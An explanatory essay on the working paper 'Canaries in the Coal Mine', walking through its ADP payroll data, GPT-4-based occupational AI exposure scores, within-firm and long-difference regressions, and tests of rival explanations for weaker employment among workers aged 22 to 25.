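# "Canaries in the Coal Mine": how the paper measures AI exposure, identifies its effect and tests the result

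## The payroll data and the exposure score

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) is a working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University, and Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who are researchers there. It examines whether employment has weakened for American workers aged 22 to 25 since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in occupations whose tasks generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) could do. By 2025, close to half of American workers were using generative AI, according to surveys. The title refers to the caged canaries that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame the miners. Similarly, if AI is going to cut employment, the effect may appear first among young office workers.

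"Canaries in the Coal Mine" uses monthly records of who works where and a score for how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. The records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The score comes mainly from an earlier study in which other researchers had GPT-4 rate thousands of work tasks.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* has had three main versions, each with a different headline estimate of the relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations. The August 2025 version estimated 13%, using data to July 2025. The November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised this to 16%, using data to September 2025. Both estimates came from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm, so that one employer's bad year is not mistaken for an effect of AI. The August 2026 version's headline estimate is 19%,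 from a simpler comparison using data to June 2026.

On the newer measure, the figure went from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% eleven months later. The published figures of 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a single series. The authors are also more cautious in the August 2026 version, where they call their findings descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI.

### The payroll records

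ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues study some of them. In the August 2026 version, they keep only firms with unbroken records from January 2021 to June 2026 and, within them, only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, the ADP analysis sample. For questions about the years before ChatGPT, they use a smaller set of firms with records back to January 2018. To protect privacy, ADP gives them each worker's year of birth but not the date, so they assign birth months using the national pattern of births. Some workers will therefore be in the wrong age band for a few months.

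These records are attractive because of their size. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, reached 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages. Splitting the survey by age and occupation leaves very few people in each group.

"Canaries in the Coal Mine" follows the same firms throughout because firms often join and leave ADP, and a count of everyone on its books would mix up hiring with ADP's success in winning clients. This limits the sample to firms that lasted five and a half years, and such firms tend to grow. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose 6.3%, compared with 3.1% for all US non-farm payrolls. The pattern by age and exposure was similar when firms could enter and leave the sample. The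 sample leans towards large firms and towards manufacturing and wholesale, and the divergence among young workers is sharper in it than in national surveys.

ADP has more than 7,000 standard job titles, such as "Plant documentation control specialist", and its research team assigns each one a code from the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of occupations. About 30% of workers have no title on file. The 2025 version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine" dropped these workers. The 2026 version carries forward the worker's occupation code from an earlier month if there is one, and otherwise uses the first code recorded later. It drops only workers who still have no code.

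The filling rule affects the size of the result more than its direction. In June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was at 0.88 of its November 2022 level with codes filled in both ways, 0.93 with codes carried forward only, and 0.92 with no filling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the filling rule does not drive their findings. That is fair as to whether employment fell, but the 12% fall with codes filled both ways is 50% larger than the 8% fall with no filling. Part of the difference may arise because filling backwards adds workers to the early months, which raises the starting level. This would also happen in the less exposed occupations, so the filling rule may change the gap between the groups less than it changes these levels.

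### How a task gets its rating

The exposure score, GPT-4 β, comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a public database that breaks American occupations down into tasks. The edition they used has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For each task they wanted to know whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. The rater had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing of the past year unless someone told it. There are three possible answers:

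- **E0, no exposure.** The model does not halve the time, or the quality suffers. Cleaning and repairing faulty products is E0, because it takes hands.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model halves the time on its own, through a chat window. Much writing, translating, summarising and coding is E1.
- **E2, exposure through software.** The model alone would not halve the time, but a program that someone could build on top of it would, for example one that searches a company's own documents. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2: the model can suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, and a doctor still has to decide.

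Raters also had a fourth label for tasks that need image tools, which the researchers merged into E2. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

The score is named after GPT-4 because GPT-4 rated every task. As a check, the researchers and a group of contractors rated a subset of the tasks, along with the broader work activities to which O\*NET links most tasks. GPT-4 and the humans chose the same class 65.6% of the time, and the correlation between their β ratings was 0.59. That is not especially high, and the researchers had already adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to the humans'. But GPT-4's own ratings matched only 76% of the time when the instructions were worded slightly differently, so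 some of the disagreement with the humans is noise in a hard judgement. This noise partly averages out over the many tasks in an occupation, and the researchers found close agreement at the occupation level, except near the top of the scale, where GPT-4 tended to score lower than the humans. The human raters also knew language models well but knew very little about most of the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat neither set of ratings as the ground truth.

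### From tasks to an occupation's score

The score for an occupation is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks in each class. The half weight reflects the fact that somebody must first build and pay for the extra software. Counting E1 alone gives a lower bound and counting E2 in full gives an upper one, and these bounds lie very far apart. In the 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. Add current and likely future software and the share is just over 46%. β sits between the two by construction, and the one-half is a judgement, not a measurement.

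Tasks do not all count equally. O\*NET marks some as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and a core task gets twice the weight. Take an invented occupation, a permit clerk at a town hall, with four core tasks and two supplemental ones:

| Task | Type | Weight | Class | Adds to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to applicants | core | 0.2 | E1 | 0.2 |
| Summarise the reports applicants send in | core | 0.2 | E1 | 0.2 |
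| Search the town's files for earlier permits | core | 0.2 | E2 | 0.1 |
| Visit building sites | core | 0.2 | E0 | 0 |
| Translate public notices | supplemental | 0.1 | E1 | 0.1 |
| Set up the hearing room | supplemental | 0.1 | E0 | 0 |

The E1 tasks have a total weight of 0.5 and the E2 task a weight of 0.2, so β = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is a high score compared with the 750 occupations for which Eloundou and colleagues give a distribution. Their median is 0.34, and a quarter of them score 0.50 or more.

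The example also shows a weakness in the weights, which ignore how long each task takes. Site visits would count for a fifth of the clerk's score even if they filled most of the week. Some results are odd; barbers, for example, come out as reasonably exposed. The researchers also tried weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings instead, and their overall findings hardly changed.

### From scores to quintiles

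The exposure scores use eight-digit codes from the 2018 edition of the occupational classification, but ADP uses the 2010 edition, so the codes have to be converted before the scores can be joined to the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first collapse the eight-digit codes to six digits, which merges closely related occupations, such as the various kinds of specialist nurse. They then convert the 2018 codes to 2010 codes with a conversion table (a "crosswalk") from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a step they improved for the 2026 version. Finally, they rank the occupations by β and divide them into exposure quintiles.

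Quintile 1, the least exposed, includes housekeeping cleaners, forklift drivers, plumbers, dishwashers and home health aides. Quintile 3 includes registered nurses, truck drivers, shop assistants and elementary school teachers. Quintile 5, the most exposed, includes chief executives, who are its largest occupation by ADP employment, as well as customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and bank tellers.

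Eloundou and colleagues define exposure, which β measures, as potential economic impact, and they deliberately do not separate tasks where AI would replace the worker from tasks where it would help. For example, a language model might halve the time that much of a chief executive's desk work takes, but firms would not necessarily do without executives. "Canaries in the Coal Mine" describes the same score as an estimate of how susceptible tasks are to "automation", a stronger word than the ratings support. If a task takes half the time, an employer can keep half the staff, or keep everyone and sell twice as much. The choice depends largely on how much more customers will buy when the work gets cheaper, which task ratings don't measure.

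β also does not measure whether people in an occupation actually use AI. For that, "Canaries in the Coal Mine" draws on a second source, the Anthropic Economic Index, which has data on the tasks people bring to the chatbot Claude.

The ratings also date from early 2023, when raters had to imagine a model far weaker than those of 2026. A general rise in capability since then doesn't change the quintiles, because they depend only on the order of occupations. But the quintiles would misplace occupations if newer models had improved much more at some kinds of work than at others. One advantage of the early date is that nobody could have adjusted the ratings to fit job losses that came later.

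### Working out the 19%

In the August 2026 version, employment of young workers fell about 11% in quintiles 4 and 5 between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew about 10% in quintiles 1 to 3. For every 100 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations at the start, about 89 did at the end. There would have been about 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the others. The headline figure, the kept-pace shortfall, is the gap between 89 and 110, which is about 19% of 110.

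Young employment in exposed occupations fell by 11%. The rest of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in less exposed occupations that the exposed ones missed, so it would be a mistake to quote 19% as the fall in employment. If the less exposed occupations had an unusually good few years for unrelated reasons, the shortfall would grow even if no exposed jobs disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the measure "requires no modeling choices". It is much more transparent than a regression, but it still depends on choices, including the starting month, the line between quintiles 3 and 4, and the exposure score itself.

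Quintiles 4 and 5 held about 57% of the sample's young workers in November 2022, so an 11% fall there lowered total young employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in the other three quintiles offset about 4 of those points, leaving young employment down 1.9%. The decline is also fairly widespread across occupations. Young employment rose in about 60% of quintile 1 occupations but in only about 30% of those in quintile 5.

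By contrast, employment grew in every age group above 25. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles, it grew by about 10%, much the same as for young workers in the *least* exposed occupations. The paper's argument relies heavily on this contrast between older and younger workers, because a general slump in demand for accountants or software should hurt 40-year-old accountants and developers as well as 23-year-olds. The contrast does not rule out a shock that falls only on beginners, such as a general hiring freeze, since people who already have jobs can keep them.

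Total employment in the sample rose about 6% over the period, and employment in quintile 5, with all ages together, rose about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses have little effect on the total. "Canaries in the Coal Mine" therefore reports no evidence of widespread job displacement, and lists this first among its six facts.

### Other ways to score exposure

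Because the results depend heavily on one set of ratings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five others. One is a 2018 score, which Brynjolfsson helped to devise, for how suitable an occupation's activities are for machine learning. Three come from Felten, Raj and Seamans, who linked AI capabilities to the human abilities each occupation requires. These are a general index from 2021 and two variants from 2023, one for language modelling and one for image generation. The fifth, by Tomlinson and colleagues in 2025, draws on users' conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

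Under all five measures, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew in the least exposed quintiles. Differences among older workers were again small. These percentages measure the fall from the November 2022 level, not how far employment fell short of keeping pace, so they are comparable to the 12% fall in the same quintile under GPT-4 β, which is within their range.

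Some agreement was to be expected because the measures overlap a good deal. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several earlier ones, including the 2018 machine-learning score and a general index by Felten and colleagues, the earlier scores and wages together accounted for roughly 60 to 72% of the variation in their scores. The agreement does make it unlikely that the decline is an artefact of GPT-4's labelling. It is weaker evidence that language models are what the declining occupations have in common, because much the same decline appears with a score published four years before ChatGPT and with another built around image generation.

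## What the firm-by-time fixed effects remove

The comparison behind the 19% adds up young workers across many employers, so it can mislead if exposed workers cluster in firms that did badly for reasons other than AI. For example, a mortgage lender and a hospital chain might each employ 100 young workers, with 80 in exposed occupations at the lender and 20 at the hospital chain. Suppose interest rates rise, the lender cuts every kind of job by 20%, and the hospital chain expands every kind by 10%. Across the two firms, exposed employment falls from 100 to 86, while less exposed employment rises from 100 to 104. A reader could attribute that difference to AI, even though exposed workers did no worse than their colleagues at either firm.

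Firm-by-time fixed effects are a standard remedy. The regression estimates a separate constant, called a fixed effect, for each firm in each month. This removes whatever affected the whole firm that month and leaves a comparison between more and less exposed jobs at the same employer. The headline figures of both 2025 versions came from this comparison.

### The equation

In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the following equation separately for each age group:

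ln E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y(f,q,t) is the number of workers of that age in firm f, exposure quintile q and month t, and E stands for the expected value. (The published equation spells out γ as a sum of indicator variables and adds an error term, which makes no difference to what follows.)

The firm-by-quintile effect, α(f,q), is a fixed baseline employment level for each quintile in each firm. A bank employs many people in quintile 5 and a builder employs few, and α removes that permanent difference, leaving only changes over time.

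The firm-by-time effect, β(f,t), captures changes in employment that are the same percentage across all five of a firm's exposure quintiles in a given month, whether the cause is a lost contract, a merger or more expensive credit. It is unrelated to the exposure score GPT-4 β. Because each age group has its own regression, β(f,t) in the young workers' regression reflects young workers only. It therefore removes the effect of a firm's freeze on hiring beginners, as long as the freeze cuts every quintile by the same proportion. A comparison between younger and older workers could not remove that effect.

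The coefficient of interest, γ(q,t), measures how far employment in quintile q in month t differs from its November 2022 level, relative to quintile 1 in the same firms. It is zero by definition for quintile 1 and for the base month, November 2022 (October 2022 in the 2025 versions). With 66 months of data, that leaves 65 months and four quintiles, or 260 coefficients for each age group. Economists call this design an event study because the coefficients trace a path before and after an event. The coefficients for the months before ChatGPT came out serve as a check, since they should stay near zero if the quintiles had been moving in step within firms.

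Suppose a firm has 40 young workers in quintile 1 and 60 in quintile 5 in November 2022, and later has 36 and 48. Quintile 1 is at 0.9 of its old level, so β for the later month is ln(0.9), or −0.105. Quintile 5 is at 0.8 of its old level, so γ is ln(0.8) − ln(0.9) = −0.223 + 0.105 = −0.118, or about −12 log points (a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm). Since 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889, employment in quintile 5 is 11% lower than if it had kept pace with quintile 1. If the firm had then lost a big contract and halved both groups, to 18 and 24, β would be much lower but γ would still be −0.118. At the lender and the hospital chain, γ would be zero.

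β removes firm-wide changes whatever their cause, and AI may be one of the causes. If a call-centre company loses its customers to chatbots and sheds staff of every kind, the whole loss goes into β and none of it into γ. So the design guards against false alarms, but it can also hide part of a real effect.

### Zero counts and margins of error

The paper fits the equation by Poisson regression, which can handle headcounts of zero. Many firms will have no young workers in some quintile in some month. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of each headcount would have to drop those cells, because zero has no logarithm, and would therefore lose the cases in which a firm stopped employing young people in exposed jobs. Poisson regression can include them because it takes the logarithm of the *expected* count, which is above zero even when the actual count is not. The headcounts don't have to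 follow a Poisson distribution for the estimates to be sound, but the equation for the expected count does have to be right.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cluster their standard errors by firm. One firm can supply 330 headcounts (66 months times five quintiles), but they are far from independent, since most people on the payroll in May are still there in June. Clustering allows a firm's headcounts to be correlated in any way and assumes independence only between firms.

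### Which firms count

A firm that employs young people in only one quintile contributes nothing to the estimate of γ, because there is no other quintile in the firm to compare them with. The estimates therefore come from firms with a mix of jobs, and how much of a mix they need depends on the sample filters.

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with at least 10 young workers in every month and at least 100 worker-months in each quintile (one worker-month is one person employed for one month). Over their 55 months of data, 100 worker-months is an average of just under two young workers per quintile each month. In 2026 they lead with looser filters, which require at least one young worker in every month and at least one in each quintile over the period. This is roughly the least that Poisson regression needs. Stricter filters shrink the sample and tilt it towards large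 firms.

The definition of a firm is also slightly loose, because ADP organises its client records around payroll accounts, which may not match legal companies. If a company paid its office and warehouse staff through separate accounts, the regression would never compare the two groups.

### The estimates in each version

The table gives γ for young workers in the last month of each version's data, in log points relative to quintile 1.

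| Version | Filters | Quintile 5 | Quintile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | strict | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| November 2025 | strict | about −15 | – |
| August 2026 | strict, as in August 2025 | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 | minimal | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Under the same strict filters, the estimate for quintile 4 barely changed between August 2025 and August 2026, but the estimate for quintile 5 shrank by more than half and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). If there were no true difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

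This result does not rule out an effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 4.7 log points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −15 to +4. The interval contains both zero and the old estimate of −11.7. With minimal filters, the estimate is a little larger and more precise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried two filter settings in between, both with at least 10 young workers a month. Requiring 10 worker-months per quintile gives −7 for quintile 5 and −11 for quintile 4, and requiring 50 gives −6 and −12. The point estimates are fairly stable, but whether the quintile 5 estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level now depends on the filters. In a footnote in both 2025 versions, they described the results as not sensitive to the filters.

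If exposure to AI drives the decline, quintile 5 should fall at least as far as quintile 4, but it falls less in every 2026 specification. The margins of error are wide, so quintile 5 may have fallen further. Most of the 2026 estimates for older age groups are statistically insignificant, and the significant ones are either much smaller than those for young workers or have the opposite sign.

### From 12 log points to 13%

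In the body of the August 2025 version the decline is 12 log points, and in the abstract it is 13%. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give 15 log points and 16%. As falls, these pairs do not match:

| Coefficient | Fall: 1 − exp(−x) | Rise: exp(x) − 1 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.12 | 11.3% | 12.7% | 13% |
| x = 0.15 | 13.9% | 16.2% | 16% |

The published percentages match the right-hand calculation, which gives the rise that would return exposed employment to where it would have been. In the invented firm, quintile 5 is 11.1% below that level and would need to grow by 12.5% to reach it. Expressed as falls, the two headline results are 11% and 14%, not 13% and 16%. The unrounded August estimate of −11.7 log points is a fall of 11.0%. On the same basis, the 2026 estimates with minimal filters are falls of 6.6% for quintile 5 and 10.7% for quintile 4. The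 gap between 11% and 13% is small compared with the margin of error, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the 13% and 16% when they recount their earlier results in the 2026 version. Log points are therefore the safer unit for comparing versions.

### Why the result left the headline

Between the first row of estimates and the third, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the code conversion and filled in missing occupation codes. They also added eleven months of data, moved the base month, and required firms to have unbroken records for longer. The third row reflects all these changes at once, so we can't tell from it how much each one mattered. The extra months probably don't explain the difference, because the raw gap widened over that time.

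Brynjolfsson and colleagues' explanation, the data pipeline, is plausible. A new occupation code can move a worker from one quintile to another within the same firm. Where a firm has only two or three young workers in a quintile, one such move changes the count substantially, but it has much less effect on a total over the whole sample.

The pipeline may also have affected the November 2025 estimate of −15. Missing occupation codes spiked in September and October 2025, and the November version, whose data end in September, left out workers without codes. This could have moved the estimate only if codes went missing more often in some quintiles than in others within the same firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not make this connection.

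Slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues prepared for a conference in January 2026 still featured the within-firm result, a 16% relative decline. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they replaced it with the kept-pace shortfall because that measure is simpler. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary dated 12 August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe the estimates that account for firm hiring as "directionally consistent" but more sensitive to specification. They add that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well the ADP results carry over to the wider economy.

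The new headline estimate varies less from one version of the data to the next, but it does not protect against the problem of the lender and the hospital chain, which the old estimate was designed to avoid.

### What the design leaves in

Even a precise within-firm estimate would not isolate the effect of AI. β removes only what affects every quintile of a firm in the same proportion, and many shocks affect some quintiles more than others. In both 2025 versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that firms may have hired too many people for exposed jobs after the pandemic and then let the numbers decline. If the hospital chain did this with its billing staff but not its cleaners, γ would fall even if AI had no effect. In 2026 they described the problem more generally as any feature of an occupation that is unrelated to AI but changes hiring even within the firm.

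If a firm stops all hiring for a year, its number of young workers in exposed jobs may also fall faster than its number in other jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and the number aged 22 to 25 depends more heavily on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains the gap, partly because they find a similar divergence in occupations that do not require a degree.

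Jobs can also move between firms. If established companies stop hiring junior developers and start-ups hire them instead, γ falls even though no jobs have been lost. The sample would miss the new jobs because it contains no firm founded after January 2021. The 19% headline figure has the same weakness. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call movement to firms outside the sample a particular concern, and they note that applications to start new businesses have been well above pre-pandemic levels. But they also cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are leaner and employ more senior people, which makes them unlikely to hire many beginners.

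### The long difference

The main regression in the 2026 version compares occupations without separating them by firm. For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate the percentage change in employment of young workers between November 2022 and June 2026. They then regress this change on the occupation's exposure quintile, giving more weight to occupations with more workers. This is a long difference, meaning that it uses two distant dates and ignores the path between them. With no controls, the coefficient for quintile 5 is the weighted average growth of quintile 5 occupations minus that of quintile 1 occupations.

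"Canaries in the Coal Mine" runs the regression on the main sample and on the smaller set of firms with records back to 2018. Its preferred sample is the smaller set, because the longer records make it possible to move the end date month by month and look at the years before the pandemic. The coefficients for young workers, with standard errors in brackets, are as follows.

| Exposure quintile | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
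|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 (0.040) | 0.064 (0.046) |
| 3 | −0.013 (0.042) | 0.000 (0.040) |
| 4 | −0.145 (0.041) | −0.164 (0.038) |
| 5 | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |

The −0.179 means that growth in the most exposed occupations was about 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed ones, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. These are percentage points of the November 2022 level, not log points. The estimates are similar for the first three quintiles and drop sharply between the third and fourth. The kept-pace shortfall uses the same boundary to separate more exposed from less exposed occupations.

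Among older workers at the firms observed since 2018, the quintile 5 coefficients range from −0.048 to 0.031, and none is statistically significant. At the firms observed since 2021, however, the coefficient for workers aged 26 to 30 is −0.074 and statistically significant, so the weakness in employment extends past age 25 in that sample.

The long difference also shows roughly how much of the gap the firm effects remove. At the firms observed since 2021, the raw gap between quintiles 5 and 1 is equivalent to about −20 log points. The within-firm estimate with minimal filters is −6.8, about a third of that. For quintile 4, about two-thirds of the gap remains. The two regressions use different mixes of firms, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that much of the quintile 5 gap is between firms. In August 2025 the within-firm and raw declines were of similar size, and Brynjolfsson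 and colleagues concluded that shocks to particular firms were not driving the trend. The 2026 estimates support that conclusion much less well for quintile 5. The between-firm part could come from something like the lender's interest-rate trouble or from AI shrinking whole companies, and neither regression can separate these causes.

Neither regression deals with both kinds of confounder. The Poisson regression removes firm-wide shocks but has no terms for other features of an occupation. The long difference doesn't remove firm-wide shocks, but it can easily include controls for those features, such as how many of an occupation's workers have degrees or how much of their work they can do from home.

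## Technology, remote work and other rival explanations

AI-exposed occupations are more likely than others to be in technology, to suit remote work and to require a degree. Any of these differences, rather than AI, could have hurt beginners after 2022. In the August 2026 version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine", Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations mainly with the long difference, which compares employment growth in each exposure quintile with growth in quintile 1.

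Some of the paper's tests are exclusions, which drop a group of occupations or firms and repeat the regression on the rest. If that group caused the gap, the gap should disappear. Other tests control for a characteristic of each occupation, such as the share of its workers with a degree, so that the exposure coefficient reflects differences between occupations that are similar in that respect. If degrees were the real cause, exposed occupations should do no worse than less exposed ones with a similar share of graduates.

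The table gives the quintile 5 coefficient for young workers in each test.

| Test | Firms observed since | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2021 | −0.193 | 0.033 |
| Without computer occupations | 2021 | −0.190 | 0.034 |
| Without technology firms | 2021 | −0.166 | 0.033 |
| No controls | 2018 | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Control for interest-rate exposure | 2018 | −0.178 | 0.041 |
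| Control for whether the job can be done remotely | 2018 | −0.173 | 0.040 |
| Control for share of job adverts offering remote work | 2018 | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Control for share of workers with a degree | 2018 | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | 2018 | −0.080 | 0.057 |

### The technology slump

Technology hiring slowed in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic boom. A change in tax law may have made the slowdown worse. From 2022, under section 174 of the US tax code, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Software developers are in quintile 5, the group most exposed to AI, so a drop in hiring them for these reasons could look like an effect of AI.

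Dropping computer occupations hardly changes the estimate. Dropping firms in the information sector and in computer systems design (industry codes 51 and 5415) shrinks it by about a seventh. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take both results as evidence against the tax explanation too. That is reasonable, although the remaining sample still includes manufacturers and drug companies, which also do research. The table also has no row that drops both the occupations and the firms. Still, a software slump can't easily explain a gap that is almost as large among receptionists, bank tellers and accountants as in the full sample.

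### Remote work

Remote work could hurt beginners because they need more supervision than experienced staff and learn partly by watching them. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) sets this out in a simple model, in which juniors take up some of their senior colleagues' time and become seniors at a rate that depends on how fast they learn. If remote work makes supervision take more time or slows learning, a junior is worth less to the firm, so it hires more seniors instead. Work that people can do from home may also be easier to send abroad.

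Brynjolfsson and colleagues first split occupations by whether people can do them from home, using Dingel and Neiman's 2020 classification. Remote-capable occupations tend to be AI-exposed, so only two of them fall in quintile 1, and few of the other occupations fall in quintile 5. The researchers therefore merge quintiles 1 and 2 for remote-capable occupations, and quintiles 4 and 5 for the rest. In both groups, employment of young workers grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations.

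The result for jobs that people can't do from home is more informative, because remote work should have had little direct effect on those jobs. The AI-exposed jobs in this group include tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks. It's doubtful that bookkeeping belongs in the group, since firms can outsource it, so the split tests the effect of remote work better than the effect of outsourcing.

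Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, took the exclusions of technology and remote-capable jobs as a sign that neither overhiring in technology nor remote work was the main cause. Lambert and Schindler disagree about remote work. They study 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measure remote work by the share of an occupation's adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day, and AI exposure by the score from Eloundou and colleagues. The two measures rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.77.

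Lambert and Schindler then test how each measure predicts the junior share of new hires from 2023. When they compare occupations within states, a one standard deviation increase in AI exposure is associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points if AI is the only measure in the regression, and 0.41 points if remote work is included. The coefficient for remote work changes less, from −1.69 on its own to −1.42 with AI exposure included. In a separate test, they match employers by their expected exposure to both shocks and find that those that had advertised remote jobs later shifted further away from juniors. They have no comparable data on which employers adopted AI, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on jobs.

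When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same specification on ADP data, they got the opposite result. The figures are percentage points of the junior share of hires in 2025, relative to 2019, per standard deviation of exposure:

| Measure | Entered alone | Entered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the data, but the definition of "junior" also differs. Lambert and Schindler define it by the seniority of the position, whereas the ADP replication defines it by the worker's age. A 40-year-old who changes career and takes an entry-level job is junior only by the first definition.

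The replication is also weaker evidence for AI than the 2025 figure suggests. When both measures are included, the AI coefficient was already −0.64 in 2022, a year that was mostly over before ChatGPT's release, so only about 0.9 of the 1.52-point fall by 2025 came after 2022. The coefficient was also −0.59 in 2018. Juniors in exposed jobs did relatively well in 2019, so measuring from that year makes the later fall look larger.

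I would not treat either result as decisive, because the two measures are so closely related that they are hard to separate, and the answer changes with the dataset. In the long difference, the advert-based control shrinks the estimate from −0.179 to −0.152, which suggests that remote work played a modest role in ADP employment. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York give remote work more weight. In comments quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), they conclude that it has "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties, and that AI may matter more from now on.

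### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate increases explain the pattern better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products.

Iscenko and Curto Millet rely mainly on timing. Job adverts for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell for the rest of that year. Employment would fall later, as people left and firms did not replace them. By June 2023, almost half of the total decline in employment among young software developers and customer service workers had already happened. They doubt that firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot in six months, and they point out that ChatGPT's version for large companies came out only in August 2023. About 38% of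 workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with under 2% in the least exposed, are in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would appear to hit only the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%. The next group also loses its oldest members, but it gains the 100 workers who have just turned 26, so its size doesn't change. They find that adverts for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which supports this explanation.

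This is a serious objection to using older workers as a comparison group, and it fits the finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the gap comes from weaker hiring rather than more departures. But a hiring freeze in 2022 cannot by itself explain the gap in June 2026. By then, roughly nine in ten of those aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had grown too old for the group, so its size depended mostly on later hiring. Something must have kept hiring in exposed jobs weak for years, and the gap continued to widen well after interest rates peaked.

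In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with a direct measure of interest-rate exposure, taken from Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), who estimated how employment in different occupations responds to changes in monetary policy. On this measure, jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little AI exposure. The gap among young workers appears in occupations with above-median and below-median sensitivity. In the 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, controlling for this sensitivity leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at −0.178.

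The researchers acknowledge that the measure has several limits. Its occupational categories are coarser than those of the AI score, and it does not separate young workers from others. Zens and colleagues estimated it from policy changes before 2020, and it mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods. The rate rises of 2022 may have affected software and finance in a way that earlier rises did not. The unchanged coefficient therefore rules out the kind of interest-rate effect that Zens and colleagues measured, but it is much weaker evidence against the kind that Iscenko and Curto Millet propose.

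Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 in their within-firm estimates, and they conceded that the earlier losses were probably due at least partly to factors other than AI. This makes the slow adoption of AI less of a problem for their account, but they can't attribute the whole fall since November 2022 to AI.

### Education

Controlling for education changes the estimate by far the most. Adding the share of an occupation's workers with a college degree halves the estimate from −0.179 to −0.091, and the smaller figure is significant only at the 10% level. When interest rates and remote work are also added, the estimate is −0.080 and no longer significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, so it is compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original estimate. At the firms observed since 2021, the estimate with the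 education control is even smaller, at −0.059, and not significant.

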